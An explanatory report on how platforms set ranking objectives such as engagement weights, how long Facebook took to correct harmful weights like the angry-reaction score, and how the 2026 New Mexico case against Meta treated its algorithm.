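# How long platforms and AI developers take to correct a harmful objective

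## What a platform's objective is and who can change it

Online platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X use software to choose what each user sees next. Delivery firms and warehouse operators use software to assign work and set its pace. Such software chooses the option that best raises or lowers a particular number. That number is its objective, whatever the owner says the product is for. Objectives have included time watched, reactions, parcels per hour and minutes per delivery. In several documented cases, an objective harmed people. Some owners changed it days later, some took years, and some have not changed it yet.

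### From a purpose to a number

A company may want contented users who keep coming back for years, but that goal is little help in programming software that has a fraction of a second to pick one post out of several hundred for one person's screen. As the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), nobody has a good way to measure how one such choice affects a long-term goal. Companies therefore rely on a metric, a measured quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. On social media the usual metric is engagement, meaning recorded user activity such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent. Engagement is attractive because the company can measure it immediately for every post in the feed.

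Most large platforms turn engagement into a ranking in much the same way. A machine-learning model estimates, for one user and one post, the probability of each action the user might take. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, which sets how much that action counts, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

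Posts with higher scores go higher in the feed. The weighted sum is the core of the calculation, but *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper that came out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, notes that the full version often has hundreds of further terms. A small example with invented figures shows how much depends on the weights. In this example, a like always has a weight of 1.

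| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 2 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| A provocative post about politics | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The photo ranks above the political post when the reply weight is 2. Raising the weight above 3 reverses the order, and at 10 the political post ranks first by a wide margin, even though the posts, the user and the model's predictions are the same.

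X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code, adds that a reply has ten times the weight of a like. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of what people have already done. A report to the moderators had a weight of minus 234, compared with 0.5 for a like, but one report does not cancel 468 likes, as a claim that circulated had it. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny, so it needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

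Changing a weight is technically trivial. When Twitter (now X) released its ranking code in 2023, it left out the weights because staff adjusted them so often that the company stored them separately, as Narayanan reported in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who follows X's code releases, logged the weight on "not interested" at −43.2 in August 2026 and then at four further values, the last of them −55.72 in early December. Where a platform took years to correct a weight, the time needed to edit it cannot explain the delay.

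### Four levels of objective

Who can change a platform's objective may depend on which objective is meant. The common complaint that platforms "maximise engagement" can mean several things, and Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four, from the goals of the whole company down to the weights in the ranking formula. They don't say who owns each level, so the owners in the last column below are inferred from each level's purpose.

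| Level | What it is | Typical measures | Who is likely to control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide goal | Headline figures that serve as goals for the company or a team | Daily active users, revenue, how often users see rule-breaking posts | Senior executives |
| Team goal | The effect of a team's changes over 6 to 12 months, against a holdout group of users who did not receive them | Change in daily users, impressions or quality | Heads of product teams |
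| Launch test | An experiment of one or two weeks that informs the decision to release a change | Change in clicks, impressions or quality | Managers and analysts who approve releases |
| Ranking weights | The numbers in the formula | Predicted clicks, predicted quality | Ranking engineers |

An engineer can propose a new weight in an afternoon, but it also has to be acceptable at the other three levels. If it reduces some harm but also lowers daily visits, it may look bad in the launch test, will count against the team at the end of the half-year, and will show up in a figure that executives watch. People at any of these levels can ask for the old weight to be restored.

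In early 2021, Facebook was trying to push posts that were "bad for the world" down users' feeds. It had asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or bad for it, and trained a model on the answers. Narayanan recounts that the first version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook released a weaker version. Because the company cared about visits, this could happen even if nobody there opposed the idea.

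The top level is hard to change because these companies sell attention. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes this point about session length, engagement and return visits, which all represent user attention that a platform can offer to advertisers. Ranking by predicted engagement also increases that attention. In a 2020 experiment, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed instead, and over the next three months those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram.

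The levels can also disagree because they cover different stretches of time. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the formula for a random group of users. A month later those users were more active than others by most measures, but two years later they were less active. A two-week launch test would probably have counted against YouTube's change and in favour of Facebook's, misleading both companies about their own long-run interests. When a repair fails in testing, safety and profit are therefore not necessarily in conflict, because the test is sometimes too short to show the long-run effect.

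### Why a metric parts from its purpose

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government tries to use it for control. The common version, known as Goodhart's law, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

In a feed, part of the reason is selection. Among ordinary posts, those that get more replies may also tend to be more worth reading. But ranking picks out posts with extreme numbers of replies, and these are more likely than most to owe their replies to something else, such as anger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2020 that fits this explanation. It found that "bad for the world" answers were more common than average among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 percent. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that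 people engage more with content as it nears the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it.

Researchers outside the companies have found a similar gap. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared each user's "Following" feed with their algorithmic "For You" feed. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

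People also adapt what they post to the platform's objective. In 2019 Facebook found that foreign administrators, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American audiences. They mainly copied and reposted material that had already drawn high engagement. A former social media producer at Fox News described deliberately posting divisive content because it drew comments, which is an effective way to do that job when the ranking weights favour comments.

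Harm on a platform does not prove that its objective is harmful. In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, although the ranked feed in that comparison already included quality terms as well as engagement. *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (Dai, Flanigan and colleagues, 2024) proves that software can over-promote certain kinds of content even when its objective matches users' welfare exactly. This can happen because some content provokes visible reactions more often than other content, so the software gathers information about it at a different rate. To blame the objective, one has to show that it rewarded the behaviour that caused the harm.

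### Quotas and deadlines

A warehouse quota is an objective in the same sense. Suppose a company expects each worker to pick a certain number of items an hour, software keeps the count, and managers warn or dismiss those who fall short. The count stands in for useful work, much as replies stand in for interest. In a feed, software does most of the searching for ways to raise the number, by trying one post after another, while in a warehouse the workers do it, and they can skip a break or lift in a hurry. Similarly, a courier with a deadline can find a better route or run a red light, and the delivery time looks equally good in the data. The formula has no term for missed breaks or red lights, which is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero.

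The optimising system in these cases therefore includes the management rules and the people working under them as well as the software, so a company can change the objective by rewriting a disciplinary rule without changing any code. A site manager who relaxes a quota still has to answer to senior managers for the number of parcels that leave the building.

### How owners repair an objective

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, looked at how large companies had changed their recommendation software and repeatedly found the same three steps. Their clearest example is clickbait. Early systems often ranked items by the chance of a click, so a lurid headline counted for more than the content behind it.

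The first step is identification, in which designers notice a bad outcome and form a concept of it, such as clickbait, which lures users into items they abandon almost at once. The second is operationalisation, in which they develop a way to find instances of the concept automatically. Yahoo and Facebook used dwell time, the time a user spends on a page before returning to the feed, and Facebook also used the ratio of clicks to shares. These hand-made measures missed many cases, and companies moved on to classifiers, models that learn from examples people have labelled as clickbait. The last step is adjustment. Designers can add the new measure to the goals the model trains on or favour launches that improve it. They can also demote or remove items just before they reach the user, which limits the damage but can leave the objective unchanged.

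Stray and colleagues criticise companies for taking problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread. They say that the user research, new metrics, data sets and training needed to fix a problem take "months if not years". They add that designers fix only the problems they notice, which favours those that affect them and their social circles. If so, injuries to couriers and warehouse workers would probably take longer to address than clickbait, which engineers see on their own phones.

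Fixing one harm may also create another. Optimizing for time spent in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but make the app more addictive. Facebook's 2018 ranking formula gave resharing a post 30 times the weight of liking it. After finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, the company cut that weight to 1.5 in 2020 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan thinks it quite possible that this second attempt backfired too, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, but only further internal documents could show whether it did.

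"Months if not years" estimates how long it takes to change an objective once somebody has decided to change it. It leaves out the time before anyone looks for the harm, and any time when the owner has evidence of harm but leaves the objective unchanged. Measuring those intervals requires five dates: when the harm began, when the owner had evidence of it, when the public found out, when the owner first acted, and when the objective changed. With those dates, one can ask what prompted the owner to act when it did in each case, and how long it had known by then.

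## How to date a correction, with Facebook's reaction weights as the example

Timing a correction requires five dates. Onset is when the harm begins, knowledge is when the owner has evidence of it, and exposure is when the public learns about it. First response is when the owner first acts, and correction is when the owner changes the objective so that it rewards the harmful behaviour less or not at all.

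The correction delay is the time from knowledge to correction, and the total delay is the time from onset to correction. The order of the five dates can vary. The public may find out about the problem before the owner has investigated it, or only after the owner has corrected it.

Many responses to a harmful objective do not correct it. If a company limits how far certain posts can spread but leaves its ranking formula unchanged, it has added a constraint. Returning to an earlier version of the software is a rollback, which corrects the objective only if the earlier version did not reward the same behaviour.

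Facebook's emoji reactions are a good case to try the method on, because leaked documents record both the weights and what staff said about them. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, disclosed thousands of internal pages to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress, and 17 news organisations obtained redacted copies.

### The reactions and the 2018 formula

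On 24 February 2016 Facebook added five reactions to its like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Facebook did not distinguish between them when choosing posts for a user's feed, as Fortune's *Facebook Won't Use New Emoticons to Target Users* (2016) reported, and it treated each much as it treated a like. The product manager Sammi Krug, quoted in Social Media Today's *Do you encourage fans to react to your Facebook posts?*, said the company hoped to learn over time how to weight the reactions differently.

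A year later, Facebook announced that reactions would count slightly more than likes and that all five would still count equally, according to TNW's *Facebook now ranks your ❤️'s above your 👍's* (2017). But Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a *Washington Post* investigation based on the leaked documents, that from 2017 a reaction counted five times as much as a like. Facebook reasoned that reacting takes an extra step and shows stronger feeling. It also tended to give very high weights to new features that it wanted people to use. Mark Zuckerberg once told a user in a public comment that the angry reaction was a way to signal dislike, although using it would have led Facebook to show that person more of the same.

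Facebook kept the weight of five for reactions when it made a larger change to its feed. People commented, liked and reshared less during 2017, and in November Facebook decided to aim the feed at "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Staff had little more than a month to decide how much each interaction should count. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and looked at experiments in which some posts had received extra likes or comments. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* lists the weights for the first half of 2018. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. A comment needed about five different words to count as significant.

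Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were:

points = weight of the interaction × closeness of the two people

The closeness figure was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. An angry reaction from a stranger was therefore worth 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 points, and a stranger's hostile comment of a few words was worth 30 × 0.3 = 9. A close friend's like earned 1 point if it counted in full, so a formula meant to bring friends together could give more points for a stranger's angry reaction than for a friend's like.

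Besides ordering the feed with the points, Facebook used them to measure the change's success, according to Hagey and Horwitz (2021) in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* report from the same leak. Lowering a weight could therefore lower the figure the company used to judge its teams. When staff announced new weights in September 2020, they discussed whether they would have to restate their goals.

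### From five points to none

| When | Angry | Other reactions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | About 1 | About 1 | Facebook had yet to learn what each reaction meant |
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | Reacting takes more effort than liking and shows stronger feeling |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | None reported |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Staff had evidence against some reactions, but the company did not want to rank emotions |
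| About 1 October 2020 | 0 | 1 to 2 | Users disliked receiving angry reactions |

The first warning came in late 2017, before the new formula launched, when an employee asked colleagues whether weighting reactions at five times a like would fill the feed with controversial posts. Someone answered that it was possible. In 2018 Facebook lowered the weight of all five reactions to four times a like.

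In April 2019 Facebook began to demote posts that drew disproportionately many angry reactions, although Merrill and Oremus could not establish from the documents where Facebook used this demotion or whether it worked. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list a document that may be related, about a test that used "p(anger)" to reduce the influence of angry reactions on ranking. The demotion was a constraint that left the weight of an angry reaction unchanged, at four points.

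In 2019, a Facebook data scientist discovered a weakness in constraints of this kind. The average post scored a few hundred points, and the company typically halved the score of a post it considered bad. But scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion. Half a billion points was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed, so the demotion had no effect on the highest-scoring posts.

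By July 2019 staff were also circulating a proposal to change the weights so that several reactions would count no more than a like, or not count at all. They had found that angry, wow and haha were more common on toxic posts and misinformation. A version from late 2019 would have kept love and sad at four points because these seemed safer. Supporters considered the proposal an easy fix that raised fewer policy concerns than trying to detect toxic comments, which was also technically hard. It required senior managers to accept that different emotions could have different values. At the last minute the company rejected a plan to apply the changes worldwide. A staff member later explained that "the voice of caution won out". Another attempt, during a debate about content that might undermine democratic norms, also failed. One employee suggested removing the angry button.

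In early 2020 Facebook cut all the reactions to 1.5 points, which reduced their influence but still gave anger the same weight as the rest. The final proposal to give anger no weight is dated 31 July. On 15 September an employee announced that this change would take effect around 1 October, along with several others. One of these would stop awarding points for deleted comments and single-character comments, because people trying to game the ranking could earn 15 points by posting a full stop.

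After the change, users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. Merrill and Oremus report no measured effect on use for the earlier cuts. For the final one, they give neither the size of the improvements nor the length of the test, and some of the benefit may have come from other changes Facebook made at that time. Even so, the result is better evidence against the weight than the earlier studies were, because it shows what happened when Facebook removed the weight. The earlier studies had found angry reactions and bad posts together, which could have happened whatever the weight was.

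### Fixing the date of knowledge

Accounts differ on when Facebook's researchers tied angry reactions to misinformation. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of Merrill and Oremus's reporting for the *Post*, dates the research to 2018. Merrill and Oremus quote the same list of problem categories, from "civic low quality news" to "health antivax content", but date the document to 2019. The study is from November of that year. The summary also gives 2017 as the year Facebook introduced the reactions, which is a year late, so 2018 is almost certainly a mistake.

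It is harder to tell whether Facebook already knew of the problem in 2017, when an employee predicted it. A former member of Facebook's integrity staff, who work on the quality and trustworthiness of content, advised caution about such exchanges when interviewed for Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*. Any employee could post about anything on the company's internal network, and many of the leaked remarks came from people who had no part in the decision and knew little about it. Because Haugen's lawyers redacted the names, outsiders often cannot tell a passing comment from an expert's judgement.

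A prediction also differs from evidence, even when it turns out to be right. People in a large company predict many harms, and most companies would look negligent if the time to correct a harm were counted from when an employee first worried about it. The 2017 warning still matters because it gave Facebook a specific effect to look for from the day it launched the formula. More than a year passed before researchers reported on that effect.

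The choice of starting date changes the answer a great deal:

| Starting point | Date | Months until about 1 October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook announces that reactions count more than likes | 27 February 2017 | 43 |
| An employee predicts the problem | Late 2017 | About 34 |
| Facebook announces the MSI formula | 11 January 2018 | 33 |
| Facebook starts to demote posts with many angry reactions | April 2019 | 18 |
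| Staff propose cutting the weight | July 2019 | 15 |
| Researchers report that angry reactions are more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts | November 2019 | 11 |
| Staff settle on a weight of zero | 31 July 2020 | 2 |

The safest knowledge date is November 2019, because the company had a study by then. That gives a correction delay of about 11 months. April 2019 is also defensible. Employees had begun collecting evidence, though they admitted they didn't have much yet, and the demotion that month suggests that somebody with authority already took the problem seriously. The correction delay is therefore between 11 and 18 months. The total delay is no more certain. It is 43 months if the weight of five began with the February 2017 announcement, and 33 if it began with the new formula. Both figures assume that the harm began as soon as the reward did, because nobody measured it at the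 time.

The end date also has to be chosen. An angry reaction was worth four points more than a like in 2017, three more in 2018, half a point more in early 2020 and one point less from October 2020. The early 2020 cut, to 1.5 points, had already removed most of the excess. Counting that cut as the correction shortens every delay that starts before 2020 by at least six months, and reduces the delay from the November study to a few months. October is the better end date for anger, because an angry reaction still raised a post's score until then. But critics and defenders can use the same documents to argue that Facebook took three years or three months, depending on the dates they choose.

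### Whether the coverage singled out anger

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to how the *Post* presented the story. Facebook gave all five reactions the same weight, so a post gained as much from a "love" click as from an "angry" one, but the headline and accompanying graphic suggested that Facebook had chosen to reward anger in particular. Techdirt also thought the article buried how quickly the company noticed the problem and adjusted.

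Facebook did give love and angry reactions equal weight, which matters for judging its motive. According to a 2020 document, users clicked angry 429 million times a week and love 11 billion times. With equal weights, love would have earned about 26 times as many points as anger across the site, though this is only a rough guide because the feed ranks posts by predicted reactions. A company trying to promote outrage is unlikely to have chosen equal weights.

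Even when all reactions have the same weight, some can do more harm than others. Anger was rare overall but much more common on misinformation and toxic posts, and those posts received the extra points. Facebook said in 2016 that it hoped to learn how to weight the reactions differently, and its staff proposed doing so in 2019. The company did not treat them differently until October 2020, more than four and a half years after it introduced them. Techdirt's objection refutes the idea that Facebook set out to reward anger, but it does not refute the complaint that Facebook kept rewarding anger after its researchers had found the harm.

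The claim about speed is weaker because it depends partly on an error. According to Techdirt, Facebook realised in 2018 that it had overvalued anger and reduced that reaction alone to four points. Merrill and Oremus say the cut applied to every reaction, and Metz found that all of them still had the same weight in December 2019. The 2018 cut therefore looks like a general adjustment rather than a correction aimed at the anger reaction.

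### What prompted the cut to zero

A trigger is the event that best explains why an owner acted when it did. It has to come before the correction, so the leak can't be the trigger here. Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero about a year before Hagey and Horwitz published the weights in September 2021. The *Post*'s article on the dispute over anger followed on 26 October.

Other press coverage came early enough to have influenced the decision. In May 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* ran a story about Facebook and polarisation, and The Verge reported on the company's frustration with it. Guy Rosen, Facebook's head of integrity, replied that the company had taken steps to reduce polarising content, sometimes at the expense of revenue. Two months later, the employees who drafted the new weights asked the communications department whether a value of 0 or 0.5 for anger would be "more externally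 defendable". But both values were cuts, and staff had first proposed a cut in July 2019, ten months before the *Journal* story. Worry about public opinion may explain why Facebook chose 0 over 0.5, but it does less to explain why Facebook cut the weight at all.

Merrill and Oremus attribute the change to accumulating evidence, notably that users consistently disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. To act on the 2019 studies, managers had to decide that anger was worth less than love, and some employees resisted, arguing that anger is a core human emotion and can be essential to protest movements. The order of events suggests that the research on users' preferences allowed Facebook to avoid this objection, since it could lower the weight because people disliked receiving the reaction, without taking a view on anger itself. Merrill and Oremus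 do not date the research precisely enough to settle this. The change was also due only a month before the US presidential election, although neither they nor Metz connect the two.

Facebook cut another weight under much more obvious pressure. It had let the weight on live broadcasts go as high as 600 to encourage live video, and one internal document linked this to the extremely rapid spread of several low-quality videos. Immediately after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the company capped the weight at 60 as an emergency measure.

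### Comments, reshares and open cases

The angry reaction was a small part of the 2018 formula. Comments and reshares could earn six times as many points as a reaction, and the evidence about them came sooner. In the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook in surveys that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, then chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that the formula rewarded divisive material. He cited a BuzzFeed post about things that white people are "guilty of saying", which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking the post or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had a commercial interest, but an internal Facebook analysis that November supported him. It found that links to BuzzFeed received more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

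By April 2019 Facebook's researchers had heard similar complaints from political parties in several countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new formula had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. The party was describing its own conduct and may have wanted to blame someone else, but parties in Spain, Taiwan and India described much the same incentive.

Facebook defended the formula in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo it sent to staff shortly before Haugen appeared on television. The company said that research on well-being had driven the 2018 change, that it had refined the formula since, and that political polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades before social media existed. Those are reasonable replies to the charge that Facebook divided the country, but the history of American polarisation doesn't address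 the researchers' narrower claim that the formula gave publishers and parties a reason to post more divisive material.

Tests in August 2018 showed that the formula slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. By early 2019, though, the ranking team had concluded that it was no longer an effective way to increase visits.

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", where the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the person who first posted the item. Later work focused on downstream MSI, a part of the formula that raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening it for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When the integrity team asked to extend the change to other subjects,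 Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it meant a material loss of MSI, the measure Facebook had introduced to improve its feed.

The next correction covered political posts. In *Political Content in Feeds*, a company notice with dated updates, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced on 31 August 2021 that some tests would put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share these posts. The change became global on 19 July 2022. The public wording was milder than that of an internal document, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes the company taking away "all weight" for predicted comments and shares.

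Unlike the cut to the angry reaction, this one reduced use of Facebook, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is...*. Complaints about misinformation rose, and established news publishers lost more views than sources that users trusted less. It is hard to say how much of this the new weights caused, because in late 2021 Zuckerberg and the board had also told staff to demote posts on sensitive topics as much as possible.

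If April 2019 is the knowledge date, the correction delay for political posts worldwide was 39 months. In September 2021, when Hagey and Horwitz published their report, the delay had no end date yet, so the same calculation would have given only a minimum of 29 months. A case is open when the owner has not yet corrected the objective, and its delay is known only as a minimum.

Leaving open cases out of a comparison makes owners look faster than they are, because the slowest corrections are the most likely to still be open. In September 2021, counting only Facebook's completed correction of the angry reaction would have given an average delay of 11 months. The correction for political posts was still open after 29 months, and including it raises the average to at least 20. That correction eventually took 39 months, which brings the average to 25.

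The minimum should end at the last date for which there is evidence that the old objective was still in place. For downstream MSI outside civic and health topics, that date may be as early as April 2020, when Zuckerberg declined to go further, even if the weight stayed for years afterwards. Without a leak, outsiders can sometimes detect a change from its effects. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) uses reactions to news organisations' posts as a stand-in for how many people saw them, and looks for changes with changepoint detection, a statistical method for finding when a series of figures shifts.

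A correction can also be reversed. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced another change in its approach to political content. Stepanov and Gupta's notice links to that announcement but does not indicate whether predicted comments and shares count again, so the correction of July 2022 may no longer be in effect.

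## Changing an objective and limiting its effects in the cases against Meta

In March 2026 juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta in trials over harm to young users. In August a New Mexico judge ordered the company to change Facebook and Instagram for teenagers in that state, and Meta settled with a coalition of 51 other attorneys general. The order and the settlement put strict limits on how teenagers can use the apps, but neither seems to have changed what Meta's ranking software is rewarded for.

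A change counts as a correction only if it alters what the software is rewarded for. The owner of a ranked feed can do this by lowering a weight in the ranking formula, removing a term, or adding one that counts against the harm. Much of the harm alleged against Meta is overuse, so one test is whether the software is still rewarded for keeping a fifteen-year-old scrolling for ten more minutes at an hour when she is allowed on the app. If it is, Meta has not corrected the objective.

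Several other measures can be mistaken for corrections:

| Measure | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | What the software is rewarded for | Removing predicted viewing time from the formula for teenagers' feeds (hypothetical) |
| Constraint | When, for how long or on whom the software may act | A daily time limit |
| Content rule | Which material or features may appear | A ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery |
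| User option | The objective, but only for people who choose the alternative | A feed in order of time |
| Payment | The owner's costs | A fund for treating teenagers |

A content rule is a constraint on particular material. A payment doesn't change the software, although the prospect of paying again may persuade the owner to correct it. The labels "constraint" and "correction" describe how a measure works, not how much good it does, and a strict constraint can prevent more harm than a minor correction.

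### From the leak to the settlement

The lawsuits against Meta came slowly after the *Wall Street Journal* published the company's internal research on Instagram and teenagers in September 2021. That research came from the same leak as the documents on reaction weights.

| Date | Event | Months since September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | A group of states sues Meta | 25 |
| 5 December 2023 | New Mexico sues separately | 27 |
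| 24 March 2026 | New Mexico jury finds against Meta, with penalties of $375 million | 54 |
| March 2026 | Los Angeles jury returns a $6 million verdict | 54 |
| 6 August 2026 | New Mexico judge orders changes and a $567 million fund | 59 |
| 26 August 2026 | The states' settlement becomes a judgment | 59 |

The states' case took 34 months from complaint to judgment, and New Mexico's took 32 months from complaint to order. Nearly half the time between the leak and the settlement passed before anyone on this list sued.

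Meta had much of the evidence before the public did. Judge Bryan Biedscheid's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026) contains several dates that could count as when Meta learned of the harm. Witnesses described an internal report showing that Meta knew by 2018 that autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications were "addictive-like". In June 2019 the company tested Instagram's recommendations to adults it called groomers and found that 26% of the people recommended were teenagers. In August 2022 staff reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use.

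These documents concern different parts of the product. Meta could have removed autoplay in 2018 without changing its ranking formula, and the 2019 tests were about which accounts Instagram suggested. For the ranking of teenagers' feeds, June 2023 is the safest date to use for when Meta knew of the problem. That month, Meta's researchers reported in one presentation both that teenagers had worse experiences of harmful content and conduct than adults and that ranking for teenagers was "especially driven by engagement terms".

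Arvind Narayanan, testifying as an expert on 17 February 2026, described a system that still maximised engagement for all users, including teenagers. This is therefore an open case, with a delay of at least 32 months. The delay would be more than seven years if counted from the 2018 report, but the knowledge in that report was about notifications and scrolling rather than ranking.

### What the New Mexico judge found and ordered

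In the first of the New Mexico trial's two phases, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The judge had told jurors to base the count on how many people under 18 used the platform because they did not know the risks, or would have stayed away had they known. The penalty therefore punished Meta for what it told users, and in principle the company could have avoided it by giving honest warnings without changing the feed.

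In the second phase, Biedscheid decided without a jury that the platforms were a public nuisance, which in law means an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. Lubin (2026), who testified in the case as an expert, writes in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* that no court had previously reached that conclusion about a social media platform.

The judge found that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement and that they harmed teenagers. He also noted that Meta could have chosen other goals. Narayanan had told the court that Meta could optimise for educational goals, give safety and well-being more weight in its formula, and ask users more often what they value. He said it could also judge its changes over long periods instead of relying on very short experiments, as he found it commonly did.

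Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, used the medical literature and a 2023 survey of New Mexico students to estimate how much of the state's youth mental health problem came from social media. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that the research does not definitively establish that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid thought Meta's experts had considered too little of the evidence and sided with Ward.

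Ward adjusted his figures for other influences that the survey recorded, but a survey from a single year cannot easily show whether social media made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers turned to social media. His estimate supports the claim that social media contributes to the problem. Because it covers every platform and feature, it does not show how much of the harm would disappear if Meta ranked posts differently.

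Biedscheid ordered Meta to change how teenagers use its apps. For five years, Meta must stop most notifications to teenagers at night and during school hours, hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them, and cap each teenager's combined use of Facebook and Instagram at 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Meta itself proposed many of the measures against overuse. The top 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spend at least 290 minutes a day on Facebook, or about 145 hours a month, so the cap would cut their use by more than a third. It would not affect a teenager who spends two hours a day on the two apps.

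Biedscheid also barred Meta from recommending a teenager's account to an adult who has no connection with them. This is the closest the order comes to changing the algorithm, but it is still a constraint, because the software can go on predicting which accounts an adult would like to follow and Meta must withhold some of them. A constraint may be enough for this harm. Biedscheid considered recommended connections between adults and adolescents the largest source of harm from grooming and sexual extortion, and Meta can specify in advance which recommendations are forbidden as long as it knows both people's ages. Overuse is harder to separate out, because the formula counts the minutes that harm a heavy user as success.

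On the formula itself, Biedscheid granted "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms".

### Why he left the algorithm alone

New Mexico had asked for fundamental changes to the algorithms. DRG News (2026) reported that before the second phase, Meta warned it might end its service in the state if it had to comply with impractical demands. Biedscheid based the refusal on several objections.

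He considered the state's requests "vague and aspirational", with nothing a court could measure, and thought they would interfere too much with the business. He used a comparison suggested by Meta's lawyers, in which the platforms are a factory, the posts and advertisements are its products, and the harm to children is its pollution. A court can order a factory to stop polluting, but rewriting the algorithm would be like putting the factory in receivership, under a manager appointed by the court. The comparison suits notifications, which Meta can switch off at night without changing any posts, but it suits ranking less well. The same formula produces both the feed and the overuse, so Meta cannot remove the overuse without changing the feed.

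The legal objection was that the requested changes would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Biedscheid had already held that Section 230 did not block the state's claim, because the claim concerned Meta's design choices and not its users' posts. But he thought an order about ranking was different because it would directly change how those posts appear. He concluded that he could restrict notifications and like counts because, of the features in the case, they were the furthest from content. He left autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations alone because they were the closest to it, although he agreed that they contribute to addictive use.

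In *Anderson v. TikTok*, one of the decisions he relied on, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok when its algorithm promoted a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old, because the algorithm's choices were TikTok's own expression. That reasoning makes it easier to sue a platform over its ranking. But if ranking is the platform's own expression, the First Amendment may well protect it from a court order to change its objective.

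Meta (2025) had raised the constitutional objection before, in a lawsuit against California's restrictions on personalised feeds. In its complaint, Meta stressed how much protected speech takes place on its services, from politics to public health. The objection has some force, since ranking determines which speech people are likely to see. But a weight on predicted viewing time does not depend on what a post says. A rule against using that weight for teenagers would apply equally to a political speech and a cooking video, although it might change which came first.

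A rule of that kind would also have been measurable, unlike the requests Biedscheid rejected. An inspector with access to the formula could check whether Meta had set the weight of predicted viewing time to zero, as Facebook did for one reaction in 2020. That would address his complaint about vagueness but would not settle the free-speech question.

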